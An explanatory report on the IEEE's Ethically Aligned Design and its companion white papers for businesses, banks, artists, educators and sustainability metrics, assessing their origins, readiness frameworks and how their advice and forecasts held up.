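# Ethically Aligned Design for Business and the IEEE's other companion reports under Konstantinos Karachalios

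## Why did the IEEE follow its main AI ethics report with shorter ones?

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is the world's largest professional body for engineers. In 2019 it had more than 420,000 members in over 160 countries. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), writes technical specifications that competing manufacturers can share, including the one Wi-Fi is based on. In March 2019 the IEEE SA published the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report of nearly 300 pages on the ethics of AI. Between 2020 and 2023 it added five shorter companion papers: two for companies in general and one each for financial institutions, artists and educators.

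### How the First Edition came about

Volunteers wrote the First Edition through the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (the Global Initiative), a programme that the IEEE SA launched in 2016. The acknowledgements credit Eileen Lach, a former general counsel of the IEEE, as a "strong catalyst" for the programme. Its mission was to ensure that everyone involved in designing such systems is "educated, trained, and empowered" to put ethical considerations first. The later papers are less surprising given that this mission involves teaching as much as drafting.

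The name is long because the volunteers thought the term "AI" was vague and preferred "autonomous and intelligent systems", or A/IS. Some later papers use AIS, for "artificial intelligence systems". Both terms mean roughly what most people call AI.

The volunteers published two drafts for public comment. Version 1 appeared in December 2016 and drew more than 200 pages of feedback. Version 2 appeared a year later, added five sections to the original eight, and drew more than 300 pages. Both drafts offered only "candidate recommendations" because the committees were still weighing the options. The First Edition dropped the word "candidate". Three committees missed the deadline, so the First Edition has no chapter on autonomous weapons, extended reality (virtual and augmented reality) or the safety of artificial general intelligence.

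IEEE documents disagree about when the work took place and how many people contributed. *A Call to Action for Businesses Using AI*, the first companion paper (hereafter EAD for Business), dates the work from 2015 and credits "hundreds" of experts. *The Benefits of a Multidisciplinary Lens for Artificial Intelligence Systems Ethics* (2023), the paper for educators, gives 2016 to 2019 and more than 700 volunteers. A resolution of the IEEE SA's Board of Governors, printed in the First Edition, puts the number at more than a thousand. None of them explains how it reached its figure, so "several hundred" is about the most that can safely be claimed.

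The finished report is 294 pages long, according to the technology news site Tech Monitor. The site quoted Raja Chatila, the Sorbonne professor who chaired the Global Initiative, as saying the report was for policymakers, engineers, designers, developers and corporations. Its eight general principles are human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. The companion papers take their ethical starting point from the First Edition.

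### White papers, standards and certifications

The IEEE's companion papers on AI ethics are not standards, even though the IEEE is a standards body. This affects what readers can expect from them.

The IEEE SA mainly produces consensus standards. Its Standards Board authorises a project, a working group drafts the text, a balloting group votes on it, and the Board approves the result. If nobody revises the standard within ten years, it loses its active status. Because a standard sets out requirements, a company can claim to meet them and others can check the claim. The IEEE began a family of standards on ethical questions, the 7000 series, alongside *Ethically Aligned Design*.

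Certification goes a step further because an assessor examines a product or process against fixed criteria and awards a mark if it passes. The IEEE also started a certification programme, first called ECPAIS and later CertifAIEd.

A white paper contains argument and advice, needs no ballot and sets no requirements. IEEE (2020) lists EAD for Business as a "Published White Paper", with no standard or standards project attached. The entry for the IEEE's *Trusted Data and Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) for Financial Services* (2021), known as the Finance Playbook, has the same label and also lists no standard or project. *Ethically Aligned Design* is itself a white paper in that catalogue. Because the companion papers set no requirements, nobody can comply with them and no auditor can test a company against them. A firm that says it "follows" EAD for Business may be sincere, but outsiders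 have no agreed way to check whether it does.

Some of the IEEE's own practices could lead a hurried reader to mistake its reports for standards. Several principles in the First Edition use "shall", which marks a binding requirement in a standard, although the principles are not binding. IEEE Xplore, the organisation's online library, lists a separate IEEE white paper, *Measuring What Matters in the Era of Global Warming*, as an "IEEE Standard" with the status "active".

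The First Edition carries a notice that its views belong to its contributors and do not necessarily reflect the IEEE's official position, although the Board of Governors endorsed the report and offered it for "consideration and guidance". The committee behind EAD for Business included employees of Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Intel and Bank of America, but they are listed with a note that they "represent themselves only", so their participation does not commit those companies to anything.

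### Karachalios and the people who led the work

Konstantinos Karachalios ran the IEEE SA while the First Edition and the first two companion papers came out. The American National Standards Institute's notice *People on the Move* (2012) announced his appointment as managing director in August 2012, with a seat on the IEEE's Management Council. He had spent 25 years at the European Patent Office, working on public policy in the later years, and held a doctorate in energy engineering focused on nuclear reactor safety. *Konstantinos Karachalios*, a biography from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credits him with championing attention to the social and ethical side of technology inside the IEEE. His public statements fit that description, though such biographies tend to be generous.

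Karachalios rejects the common belief that technology is neutral, and so holds that engineers share responsibility for what their systems do to people. He put this most bluntly in the abstract of a 2024 talk, in *Leadership Strategies for Innovation and Technology*, where he wrote that the technical communities building today's platforms "cannot pretend anymore that we have nothing to do with the outcome". He had in mind children who cannot leave their phones and citizens split into hostile tribes. He thought symbolic repentance was beside the point and wanted engineers to work with legislators and regulators.

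He made a milder version of the case in 2020. In July, Faggella (2020), in *Formation of Ethically Aligned AI Standards*, interviewed him for a business podcast about the early stages of AI standards and policy around the world. That December he gave the Christmas lecture of the IEEE's UK and Ireland section. In his slides, *The Four Words Defining our Future*, Karachalios (2020) translated "ethics" for engineers as "applied ethics" or "responsible design", to be settled at the start of a project with help from other professions. Most of the lecture was about sustainability and children's data. By 2024 he had left the managing director's post and become a strategic advisor to the IEEE's executive director.

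It seems fair to call Karachalios the sponsor of the series rather than one of its authors. The First Edition thanks him for "leadership and constant support", and he and three others signed the introductory statement of the IEEE's *Trusted Data and Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) for Financial Services*. He also wrote a separate report on climate, children and AI with the economist Nicholas Stern and John C. Havens, according to VentureBeat's *IEEE calls for standards to combat climate change and protect kids*. But he is not on the committee list of EAD for Business or among the named contributors to the papers for artists and educators.

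Havens, the Global Initiative's executive director, sat on the EAD for Business committee, signed the Finance Playbook's introduction with Karachalios and Chatila, co-wrote the educators' paper, and is listed as the contact in the artists' paper. Chatila, the Initiative's chair, also sat on the business committee, whose co-chairs, Adam Cutler and Milena Pribic, were both designers at IBM. The fourth signatory of the Finance Playbook's introduction, Pavel Abdur-Rahman of IBM Canada, chaired that project, so IBM staff led the first two companion papers.

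### Why shorter papers

The most obvious reason is length, though this is partly an inference. The First Edition runs to nearly 300 pages, including a 71-page chapter on law, and few product managers will read that much. The separate glossary adds more than 200 pages. The First Edition also begins with philosophy, moving from Aristotle's idea of eudaimonia, or human flourishing, to Kantian, Confucian and Ubuntu ethics, while EAD for Business opens with "Hi there" and assumes the reader may be starting a first AI project.

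In *IEEE Initiative on Ethical Design Is Making Headway*, an article Desmond wrote for the trade publication AI Trends early in the pandemic, Havens said that, after the success of a more focused document drawn from the full report, he was working on guides for parents, artists, the financial industry, health and sustainability. The plan later changed, as none of the five companion papers is a guide for parents or for health care. IBM had already produced a short guide, *Everyday Ethics for AI*, which refers to the IEEE's work. Desmond described it as 26 pages long, with five areas of focus, each with recommended steps and an example. The IEEE's Finance Playbook was much longer, at nearly 100 pages, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How the Financial Industry Can Apply AI Responsibly*.

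By 2020 companies, governments and campaign groups had also produced so many statements of AI principles that the IEEE's could be overlooked; Havens put the number at "maybe 80". Many of them were similar. In *Principles to Practices Gap*, an article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, Anat Fanti, Michael Lennon and others observed that such documents commonly present high-level principles, and gave Google's "Be socially beneficial" as an example. Another general list would have added little. A guide for bank risk officers had far fewer rivals, and the finance group believed its project was the first global one of its kind for a single industry.

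Havens and his colleagues also wanted to move from principles to practice, as they had promised before. The First Edition's opening chapter is titled "From Principles to Practice", and Havens used the same phrase on the day the report was released. Tech Monitor asked that day whether industry or policymakers would "pay the blindest bit of attention". The companion papers were in effect a second attempt, each written for a named audience.

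The shorter reports vary a good deal in how practical they were meant to be. The finance group offered banks a roadmap. The business committee described its paper as "meant for generating awareness" and left deeper guidance to later ones. Clancy and Tweed (2022) wrote *The Voice of the Artist in the Age of the Algorithm* to start a discussion and expressly avoided setting out principles or guidelines, although they closed with three recommendations. The wish to offer practical guidance therefore explains the Finance Playbook well but hardly explains the artists' paper.

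The IEEE also wanted to recruit volunteers, because the Global Initiative relied on them and short papers are a good way to find more. The business committee issued its paper as a request for input, asking readers for their "stories from the AI ethics trenches" and inviting them to join. The finance and artists' groups made similar appeals.

### The companion papers in order

The First Edition of Ethically Aligned Design (EAD) came out in March 2019, EAD for Business on 6 April 2020, and the Finance Playbook on 6 April 2021. Desmond's article opens by mistakenly giving March 2019 as the publication date of "Ethically Aligned Design (EAD) for Business". This could lead a reader to credit the 20-page paper with the three years of work by hundreds of people that went into the First Edition.

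ANSI's *IEEE Publishes Paper* (2023) announced the second business paper on 23 August 2023 as an extension of the first, but did not give its length. The paper's introduction, reposted in beSpacific's *Prioritizing People and Planet as the Metrics for Responsible AI*, says the paper will give business readers direction. The educators' paper is undated, so the year below comes from the IEEE's file, which dates from July 2023.

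| Title | Year | Length | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Call to Action for Businesses Using AI* (EAD for Business) | 2020 | 20 pages | Companies starting or already running AI projects |
| *Trusted Data and Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) for Financial Services* (Finance Playbook, Version 1.0) | 2021 | Nearly 100 pages | Executives and technologists at financial institutions |
| *The Voice of the Artist in the Age of the Algorithm* | 2022 | 16 pages | Artists, arts organisations and policymakers |
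| *The Benefits of a Multidisciplinary Lens for Artificial Intelligence Systems Ethics* | 2023 (file date) | 31 pages | Educators, trainers and practitioners |
| *Prioritizing People and Planet as the Metrics for Responsible AI* | 2023 | Not given in ANSI's notice | Business readers |

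## What does Ethically Aligned Design for Business tell a company to do?

The first companion paper, the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design for Business*, opens by arguing that companies should spend money on AI ethics. It then gives advice on culture, records and hiring, followed by a one-page table for judging a company's progress. The committee wrote it for readers with no background in ethics. Most of the advice is sensible, and the part on record-keeping is specific enough to use as it stands, but the table is hard to apply.

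### The business case

The committee treats the protection of human rights as the first principle for any technology, citing the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations endorsed in 2011. It adds that companies need further principles because some harms worth preventing don't violate anyone's rights.

From there the argument is commercial. Ethical practice, on this view, wins the trust of customers and investors, protects the company's reputation and raises staff morale. The main figures come from consultancies:

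- Capgemini reported in July 2019 on a survey of 1,580 executives in ten countries and more than 4,400 consumers in six. If an AI interaction led to ethical issues, 41% of consumers said they would complain, 36% would demand an explanation and 34% would stop dealing with the company.
- Capgemini also found that 41% of senior executives had abandoned an AI system after someone raised an ethical issue.
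- Deloitte found in 2018 that 32% of executives familiar with AI put its ethical risks among their top three concerns about the technology.
- PwC found that 85% of chief executives expected AI to change their business within five years, and that 84% thought AI decisions must be explainable to be trusted.

All three firms sell advice on AI and gain when executives worry about it. Two PwC employees also sat on the committee. The figures may well be right, but they would be more credible from a source with nothing to sell. The consumer figures also reflect what people said they would do, which is a weak guide to what they do. Even so measured, about two-thirds of consumers did not say they would leave.

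The committee gives no figure or source for the claim about morale. It also does not estimate what an ethics programme would cost, which a finance director would want to know early.

This matters because the committee tells readers to quote its statistics when they make the case to colleagues. Havens (2022) was still presenting the Capgemini consumer figures in *The Role of Ethically Aligned Design for Business* two and a half years after they came out. A newer business case from IBM, which also sells such services, has similar limits. Executives in its survey named increased trust as the leading benefit of investing in AI ethics (61%), yet 53% said their own governing bodies for AI ethics were not effective.

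### Two waves of culture change

The IEEE committee expects a company's culture to change in two waves. In the first, the company introduces large numbers of staff to AI ethics, for which it needs people who can teach and set up programmes. In the second, it finds an advocate, or "evangelist", in each part of the business who can explain what the ideas mean for the work done there. A payments team and a marketing team face different problems, so a general course is of limited use to either.

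The committee wants the company to find any employees who are already doing this work without an official role, and to give them resources and visibility. It singles out product managers as people to win over. It considers emotional intelligence the key skill in both waves, meaning the ability to think about users as whole people and look past short-term results.

Much of this advice would apply equally well to a campaign on workplace safety. It also relies heavily on goodwill, because such an advocate can ask a product manager to delay a launch but cannot require it.

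### From risk lists to red teams

The practical steps begin with a webinar about the paper and copies for senior leaders. The company then recruits a core team from several disciplines, including decision-makers. The team works with executives to derive ethical principles from the company's existing values.

At the start of every design phase, the team should agree on the likely benefits and risks and draw up a taxonomy of risks, a sorted list of what could go wrong, so that the company can deal with the most serious problems first. For a recruitment tool, the list might separate unfair rejection of applicants from leaks of their personal data and rate each for severity. The committee provides no taxonomy and leaves the subject to a later paper.

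It also recommends participatory design, which means working with the people a product is for while there is still time to change it. If a product could disproportionately harm a group, such as women or people of colour, the company should bring in experts from the affected communities.

The advice on records is the most usable part of the paper. For each project, the committee suggests that a company keep:

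- the product's goals, audience and intended uses
- its "non-goals", meaning the people who should not use it and the purposes it is not meant for
- the risks, each with a rating, and plans for dealing with unintended consequences
- key decisions, notes from ethical reviews and the names of team members past and present
- customer feedback and known incidents
- a model card for each model and a datasheet for each data set

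The committee does not define model cards or datasheets. The IEEE's *AI Ethics and Governance* later explained that a model card records how an algorithm was designed, its intended uses and how its developers evaluated it. A datasheet records who collected the data, how and why, what the data contains and what it is unsuitable for. Suppose a company wants to reuse a model in a product for children. Someone who read these documents would learn from the datasheet that the data came only from adults, and might find that the non-goals ruled out the new use.

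To make all this last, the company should reward ethical decisions, define measures of success (KPIs), create or adapt its governance structures and put ethics on the board's agenda. The committee also suggests ethical "red teams", internal groups that look for ways people could abuse a product and for ordinary uses that could turn out badly.

The paper's main omission is that it gives nobody the power to stop a product. The IEEE has since corrected this in its newer advice to companies, which ends with a stage at which each proposed use of AI is approved, sent back for revision or rejected. The IEEE also warns there that policies without consequences "inevitably fail".

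Such power still seems uncommon. Frimpong and Botchey (2026), in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, surveyed 351 organisations, of which 285 answered a question about the authority of their most senior AI governance role. Only 58 said the role could approve or veto AI systems, and 39 called it symbolic. The sample was not representative, so these figures are a rough indication at most.

### Skills and hiring

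The IEEE committee lists 17 skills for AI ethics work. Some are technical, such as knowing the conditions in which a system fails and how it can perpetuate existing biases. Others come from the humanities and social sciences, including ethical theory and research in psychology. The rest are management skills: negotiation, running programmes and influencing other departments.

No single candidate is likely to have all 17, and the committee does not rank them. It says, correctly, that the right combination depends on the company, but this gives recruiters little guidance. It says more firmly that ethicists are most useful when they have a working knowledge of machine learning, and that senior executives and sales staff should learn the basics too. For now, it recommends finding technologists with a good grasp of mathematics and statistics and pairing them with non-technical colleagues.

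Ethically Aligned Design for Business advises companies that do not hire separately for ethics to train their technologists to carry out AI audits. These audits check whether a model suits its purpose, whether it might be biased and whether it works as intended. The committee compares them to independent audits of a company's accounts, but the comparison is awkward because technologists who audit their own employer's models are not independent. The paper does not suggest how to protect them from pressure.

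### The AI Ethics Readiness Framework

The AI Ethics Readiness Framework is a table with four rows and four levels: lagging, basic, advanced and leading. In the shortened version below, the lagging and leading columns are clear, but the split between basic and advanced is approximate and follows the order of the original entries.

| | Lagging | Basic | Advanced | Leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and people | Staff look for resources themselves, with no official support | The focus is on compliance | Experts sit on review and advisory boards | Ethics is part of every role, of onboarding and of ordinary decisions |
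| Leadership | Leaders recognise AI ethics but do not prioritise it | Leaders have introductory training and compliance-focused knowledge | Leaders keep up with what teams are doing | Leaders champion the work, and incentives reward ethical behaviour |
| Metrics | No clear measures beyond general talk of principles | Basic qualitative measures, such as human rights assessments | Measures of user trust, and a taxonomy of risks | Goals for trust, constant user feedback and a link to revenue |
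| Organisational impact | Effects stay within separate teams | Company-wide principles connect to practices between teams | Staff at all levels understand the work and are accountable for it | Products, and the company's relationship with users, change direction |

Some of the entries are odd. The metrics row includes differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person, and "common vulnerabilities and exposures", a public catalogue of software security flaws. Neither measures how ethically a company behaves. The leadership row mentions collective agreements, which many companies do not have. The link to revenue could also backfire, because a company that values trust for the revenue it brings in has a reason to stop pursuing trust when that revenue dries up.

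Take an invented company, Marlow Freight, which has 600 employees and uses AI to schedule its drivers.

- **Training and people:** Marlow has a review board with two outside experts, which suggests "advanced".
- **Leadership:** Its directors took a half-day introductory course and have not returned to the subject, so they are at "basic".
- **Metrics:** Its annual report mentions fairness, but nobody measures it. That is "lagging".
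- **Organisational impact:** When drivers objected to a feature that ranked them by how likely they were to resign, Marlow dropped it and began consulting them before each release. That looks like "leading".

Marlow is at a different level in every row. If the levels are numbered one to four, its average is 2.5. By its weakest row, it is lagging, but its sales team could cite the last row and call it leading. The committee does not say how to choose between these results or set a threshold for readiness. It also does not say whether a company must satisfy every entry in a box or only one. The original table mentions required workshops as well as review boards, so Marlow's first result is open to dispute if it runs no workshops.

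The exercise would still do Marlow some good, because its managers would see that they measure nothing and so could not tell whether the next version of the scheduler treats drivers better or worse.

The committee offers no evidence that moving up the table reduces harm. The nearest evidence comes from a survey for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which used a different four-level scale. Average maturity rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at 8%, and among those the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. More mature companies may notice more incidents, so this does not show that maturity is useless. A quarter of respondents said their responsible AI policies had reduced incidents, but that is their own impression.

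Other organisations have similar tables, and *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) criticises AI ethics maturity models as a group because each uses its own stages and dimensions of progress. Microsoft's has five stages, for example, and one from Ethical Intelligence has three. A company rated "advanced" on the IEEE's table could be rated very differently on the others.

The IEEE committee meant the paper only to raise awareness, which is a reasonable defence. The committee also warns that what works for a company of 20 people may not work for one of 200,000. A single pass mark for companies of such different sizes would probably have been a mistake.

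The defence is weaker for the table. The committee tells readers to assess their teams with it and offers the same table to companies of every size. A 20-person firm, however careful, is unlikely ever to have a review board, advisory boards and an advocate for each product. The framework is useful as a meeting agenda, but companies should not publish the result as a rating.

### How two predictions turned out

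The committee supported its hiring advice with a forecast from the research firm Gartner (2019) that more than 75% of large organisations would hire "AI behavior forensic, privacy and customer trust specialists" by 2023. That is a much wider group than AI ethicists. The forensic specialists were to look for bias in models before and after release. Many large companies already employed privacy specialists, so on a generous reading the forecast was close to true when Gartner made it.

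On the narrower reading, it almost certainly failed. In a July 2024 survey for McKinsey's *The state of AI*, 6% of the 1,491 respondents said their organisations had hired AI ethics specialists, and 13% said they had hired AI compliance specialists. The survey included companies of all sizes and seems to have covered only the previous 12 months, so it would miss earlier hires. Even so, both figures are far below 75%.

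Frimpong and Botchey asked which roles existed, and this avoids the problem of earlier hires. AI ethics officers were present in 2.6% of organisations in North America and 12.2% in Asia-Pacific, the lowest and highest regional figures. Algorithmic auditors, probably the closest match to Gartner's forensic experts, were present in no more than 4.1% of organisations in any region. Responsible AI leads were more common, at 21.9% to 40.8%. About 45% of the organisations had fewer than 250 employees, which lowers the figures if larger companies hire more of these people. But the researchers sought organisations that used AI or had shown an interest in governing it, which should raise them.

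In 2020 the committee said that people trained in both ethics and machine learning were hard to find, and that it expected this to change in five to ten years. That period, 2025 to 2030, has not ended. In a survey by IAPP (2025), the professional association for privacy specialists, 23.5% of respondents said that finding qualified AI professionals was a challenge. Newer AI governance programmes often hired managers with experience in fields such as privacy, which suggests that companies are filling these jobs by retraining people from related professions. Stanford HAI reports that 59% of organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle to responsible AI in 2025, up from 51% a year earlier. Neither survey counts people trained in both fields, but the shortage does not seem to have gone away.

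## What did the later papers add for banks, sustainability staff, artists and teachers?

The second companion paper began as a two-day course for senior executives, which the IEEE, the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, Scotiabank and IBM developed in early 2019. The course covered AI ethics, decision-making with analytics and Canadian privacy law. They called it a certification programme, although it did not certify any AI systems.

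The IEEE's Finance Playbook grew out of that collaboration two years later. It is the most practical of the later papers, though its advice on lending is weaker than a bank would need. The papers on sustainability, art and teaching contain good ideas but give readers less to act on.

### Why rival banks worked together

More than 50 people from Canada, the United States and Britain contributed to the playbook. Canada's six major banks (RBC, TD, CIBC, BMO, Scotiabank and National Bank) took part, as did credit unions, pension funds, law firms and technology companies.

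According to Smith School of Business' *The Route to Trusted AI*, the banks cooperated because they expected regulation and wanted to agree on the main issues first, and because they feared that one bank's mistake would damage trust in all of them. Stephanie Kelley, a doctoral researcher at the school who co-wrote the playbook, said that Canadian banks sell similar products, so the whole industry would probably suffer if one of them used AI unethically. Some banks were also new to AI. An executive at one major bank said in late 2019 that staff "weren't even allowed to say artificial intelligence until six months ago".

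The playbook's academic team carried out fifty in-depth interviews at more than twenty financial organisations in ten countries. They spoke to data scientists, lawyers, compliance and risk staff, executives and several regulators. These interviews are better evidence than the consultancy surveys behind EAD for Business, because the researchers asked people in the industry how they worked.

The team drew its advice from habits it observed at "leading" firms, but the roadmap chapter does not explain how the team decided which firms were leading. It also offers no evidence that these firms treated their customers any better.

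### The roadmap and its levels

The playbook's central tool is a roadmap for the next one to three years. It divides the work into three "building blocks":

- People: a workplace climate that supports the responsible use of data and AI, backing from leaders, an ethics strategy, and education across the firm.
- Process: ethical principles, governance, KPIs for that governance and, eventually, standards and certifications.
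- Technology: eight steps that run from preparing data and protecting privacy to testing models and maintaining them once they are in use.

A firm that puts these in place should end up with certified AI applications, sound governance with annual public reporting, and support from its executives. Listing executive support as a result is odd, because the firm already needs its leaders' backing at the start.

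The IEEE had an interest in the emphasis on certification, because it was developing its own certification programme at the time. Pavel Abdur-Rahman, who chaired the project, told IEEE Spectrum that one purpose of involving the industry was to "drive adoption of the IEEE standards". Banks should know about this interest when they read the advice, though it does not make the advice wrong.

The finance group sorts firms into four levels of readiness and matches each of twenty common uses of AI to the level a firm should reach before trying it. A separate chart ranks the uses by value and priority.

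| Level | A typical firm at this level | Uses matched to it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Has barely started, or has some core technology and little else | High-frequency trading and automated investment advice, fraud detection, anti-money-laundering checks, document processing, expense claims |
| Developing | Has core technology and a supportive climate, but is still winning over leaders or drafting principles | Loan and deposit pricing, estimates of a customer's lifetime value, customer segmentation, cybersecurity, automation of routine tasks, debt collection, customer service |
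| Advanced | Has principles and strong support from leaders, but lacks widespread training and does not measure its governance | Personalised marketing, choosing the next contact with a customer, credit adjudication, tracking customer sentiment, model validation and bias detection |
| Leading | Measures its governance, trains staff across the firm and works with standards bodies | Recruitment, staff retention, audit |

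The group says several of its factors correspond directly to the AI Ethics Readiness Framework in EAD for Business. The playbook is more specific because it connects a firm's level to decisions about particular products. A manager can use it to argue that the bank is not ready for a project, which is hard to do with the earlier table.

It also gives firms more help in moving up. A 20-minute anonymous survey estimates a firm's readiness, and the group reviews about twenty outside resources, including a toolkit for testing whether a model is fair. For each resource, the group gives a recommended level and lists the ethical principles the resource addresses. These principles come from the European Union's list of seven rather than the IEEE's own eight.

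The labels in the two IEEE tables are easy to confuse because "Basic" is the lowest level in the playbook but the second lowest in EAD for Business. IEEE Spectrum added to the confusion by calling the playbook's levels early, developing, advanced and mature.

Some of the matches are also hard to defend. The group describes high-frequency trading as fully autonomous, yet considers it suitable for firms at the basic level. It reserves personalised marketing for advanced firms, even though the appendix calls it a "quick win" that is easy to carry out.

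The level assigned to bias detection is a more serious problem. The appendix lists fairness among the concerns about fraud detection, which a basic firm may use, and says that every AI system a bank adopts needs some way of being checked. But it reserves bias detection for advanced firms. A basic bank that followed the map could therefore be running fraud detection before it was ready to test the system for bias.

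### Following a loan application through the playbook

Credit adjudication, the decision to grant or refuse credit, is fourth in the list of uses and is matched to the advanced level. The appendix says AI is commercially attractive here because it can assess a customer's risk more fully than a credit score can, and can decide simple applications instantly, leaving staff to examine the complicated ones.

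The group flags concerns about fairness, transparency, and social and environmental well-being. It gives the use medium priority because banks already make good credit decisions with existing tools. It expects the priority to rise as competitors get better at judging and pricing risk.

So under the playbook, a bank at the developing level should wait until it has its leaders' support and a set of principles. This advice is clear and probably good. But an advanced firm, as the playbook defines it, does not yet measure its governance, so it could start refusing loans by machine without knowing whether its safeguards work.

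The entry on credit also has little detail. The group lists human oversight as a concern for expense claims but not for loans. It gives lenders no steps for explaining a refusal or letting an applicant ask for a human decision, although it discusses both in its entry on recruitment.

In the chapter on regulation, the group describes Quebec's Bill 64, which would require organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions and the factors behind them. Lenders need this information but would miss it if they read only the entry on credit.

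Loan pricing raises the same three concerns, yet a firm at the developing level may use AI for it. This seems inconsistent, since a high enough interest rate can prevent a customer from borrowing as effectively as a refusal.

### From climate policy to company KPIs

The IEEE's work on sustainability started with a broader paper, *Measuring What Matters in the Era of Global Warming*. The IEEE lists its publication date as 30 November 2020, but a version was probably available by March, because VentureBeat covered the paper before the IEEE released its 7010 standard that April.

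The paper makes three recommendations:

- Move towards a "new climate economy" and identify AI that helps the environment, for example in managing water supplies or fisheries.
- Protect children's data and their future. The paper argues that the internet treats every user as an adult.
- Judge success by human well-being and the state of the environment as well as by profit or economic growth.

The third recommendation matters most for companies. Havens, one of the authors, suggested that a maker of autonomous vehicles might never have heard of the Better Life Index, which the OECD uses to compare well-being across countries. Even if it knew of the index, the carmaker would still have to work out what a national measure implies for its next model.

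*Prioritizing People and Planet as the Metrics for Responsible AI*, the 2023 sequel to EAD for Business, relates the argument more closely to a company's own work. Thai gives the fullest public account of its advice in *Unveiling a Sustainable Future*, written for FARI, a Brussels AI institute whose co-director sat on the paper's committee. The committee set out three steps.

In the first, "assess", a company asks its employees what well-being means to them and considers how to reward staff for putting people and the planet before profit. The company then chooses measures that fit its values. The committee suggests the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, on issues such as poverty, health and climate, and a set of measures from the World Economic Forum's business council.

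The second step, "apply", is to use those measures. Employees start with their own roles, build the UN goals into product design, and connect the new measures to the company's existing reports and KPIs. This is sensible, because managers tend to ignore measures that aren't among the figures they are accountable for.

In the third step, "amplify", the company looks for things that strongly affect employees, partners or customers but that nobody measures properly. It also adjusts its governance to its size and gives the work to people in existing roles, which is more realistic for small firms than a structure that depends on several boards. The committee adds a Well-Being Metrics Readiness Framework, the series' third table for judging a company's progress.

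The committee argues for this on the grounds that organisations "risk causing unintended harm" when they plan mainly around financial indicators, as ANSI quoted it. But most of the KPIs Thai describes are groups of related indicators, and a company still has to turn them into something it can count.

Marlow Freight, the invented company that schedules its drivers with AI, might begin with the UN goal on decent work. Its drivers say predictable hours matter most, so it adds a KPI for shifts changed at less than a day's notice. Later it notices that nobody has asked how the schedule affects the drivers' sleep, so it starts asking.

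### Can a company trace well-being to one AI system?

If sick leave at Marlow fell by a fifth after the new scheduler arrived, the scheduler might be the cause, but so might the pay rise that month or the mild winter. The broader the measure, the harder it is to identify the cause. A company can count late shift changes and link them to its software fairly easily, but it has little hope of showing that one scheduler changed a town's mental health.

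IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI affects human well-being, is a partial answer. The finance group explains well-being as long-term flourishing rather than happiness. It includes physical and mental health, the natural environment, access to education and feeling safe.

The method is a well-being impact assessment. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it uses consultation with the people concerned and existing, scientifically valid indices. The results are meant to guide product development, show where a system needs improvement and help manage risks. The assessment covers direct and indirect effects, whether intended or not, so Marlow would have to consider drivers' families as well as the drivers.

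This should help a company choose better measures and notice harm earlier. To tell whether the scheduler caused a change, though, Marlow would still need a comparison, such as introducing it at half its depots and waiting before extending it to the rest.

In *IEEE 7010* (2020), an article explaining the standard, members of its working group acknowledged that "there is not much known" about building well-being measurement into organisations and described the standard as initial guidance. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) applied a well-being impact assessment to a case study of AI and ecosystems. A single case can show others how to carry out an assessment, but it cannot establish how well the method isolates the effects of one system.

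The practical guidance still looks unfinished, because IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, set up to continue the work on IEEE 7010, says it "will produce" implementation guidelines. In a more ambitious compendium on sustainability, IEEE (2024) asks how technology and policy could become "Planet Positive" by 2030, which means doing good as well as avoiding harm. A company that wants a few measures for one product will probably find the 2023 paper more useful.

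### Artists and teachers

The artists' paper starts from thirteen questions about AI and intellectual property that the United States Patent and Trademark Office put to the public in October 2019. One was whether developers could legally train AI on human work. Clancy and Tweed write that the artistic community was not prepared to answer, and their paper is largely an attempt to prepare it for the next time.

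The paper recommends that artists organise to influence how companies develop AI. It also recommends that AI systems respect artists' intellectual property, whether or not the use is commercial, and that AI systems in the arts follow human-centred principles and sustainable design.

The advice to organise is the most useful, because unions and arts organisations can act on it straight away. The authors suggest that these bodies define the harms that matter to their members, such as lost income. The recommendation on intellectual property is vaguer. It leaves unclear whether developers who want to respect an artist's work should ask permission, pay a fee or give credit.

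The authors want stronger protection for artists, but they also welcome AI as a challenge to the idea of the artist as sole author, since all art draws on a community. They don't resolve the tension between these positions. If authorship is collective, it is harder to say who should be paid when a company trains a model on a song.

The educators' paper came from an IEEE committee that brought together more than 50 educators and practitioners over five years. The paper's main argument is that no single discipline can cover AI ethics. The committee distinguishes four kinds of collaboration, from experts working side by side within their own fields to teams combining their fields into a new approach.

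The classroom suggestions are more helpful than these definitions. Lecturers can invite colleagues from other departments and start with easy questions, such as what made sense that day. Students can study real failures from the AI Incident Database or discuss films and novels.

The best exercise is a symposium about the launch of a fictional AI product. Each expert names the most serious concern, and a moderator asks them why. A lawyer will probably talk about compliance while a marketing specialist worries about the brand, so students can see how people's training affects what they notice. A teacher could run this next week, but someone designing a whole course would need much more, because the paper has no syllabus and no way to test what students have learned.

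### What the IEEE promised and what appeared

The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design for Business* was introduced as the first paper in a series. That series and the other groups' plans had mixed results.

| Announced | Result |
|---|---|
| Business papers on building skills, review boards and taxonomies of risk | None among the five companion papers; the one business sequel, in 2023, was about metrics |
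| Guides for finance, artists and sustainability | All three subjects received papers |
| Guides for parents and health care | Neither is among the companion papers, although *Measuring What Matters* discusses children's data |
| Later versions of the Finance Playbook | The IEEE's catalogue entry is for Version 1.0 and mentions no successor |
| Quarterly surveys of financial firms, with anonymous results in later versions | The catalogue entry mentions no results |

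The IEEE may have covered some of these subjects under other titles. Its newer advice on AI governance, for instance, covers some of what a paper on review boards would cover. But the series does not include the paper on risk taxonomies promised in EAD for Business.

The finance playbook gives conflicting deadlines for comments towards a second version. The opening pages give "1 May 2021 and 1 June 2021", while the appendix gives 15 April 2021, only nine days after the IEEE published the playbook.

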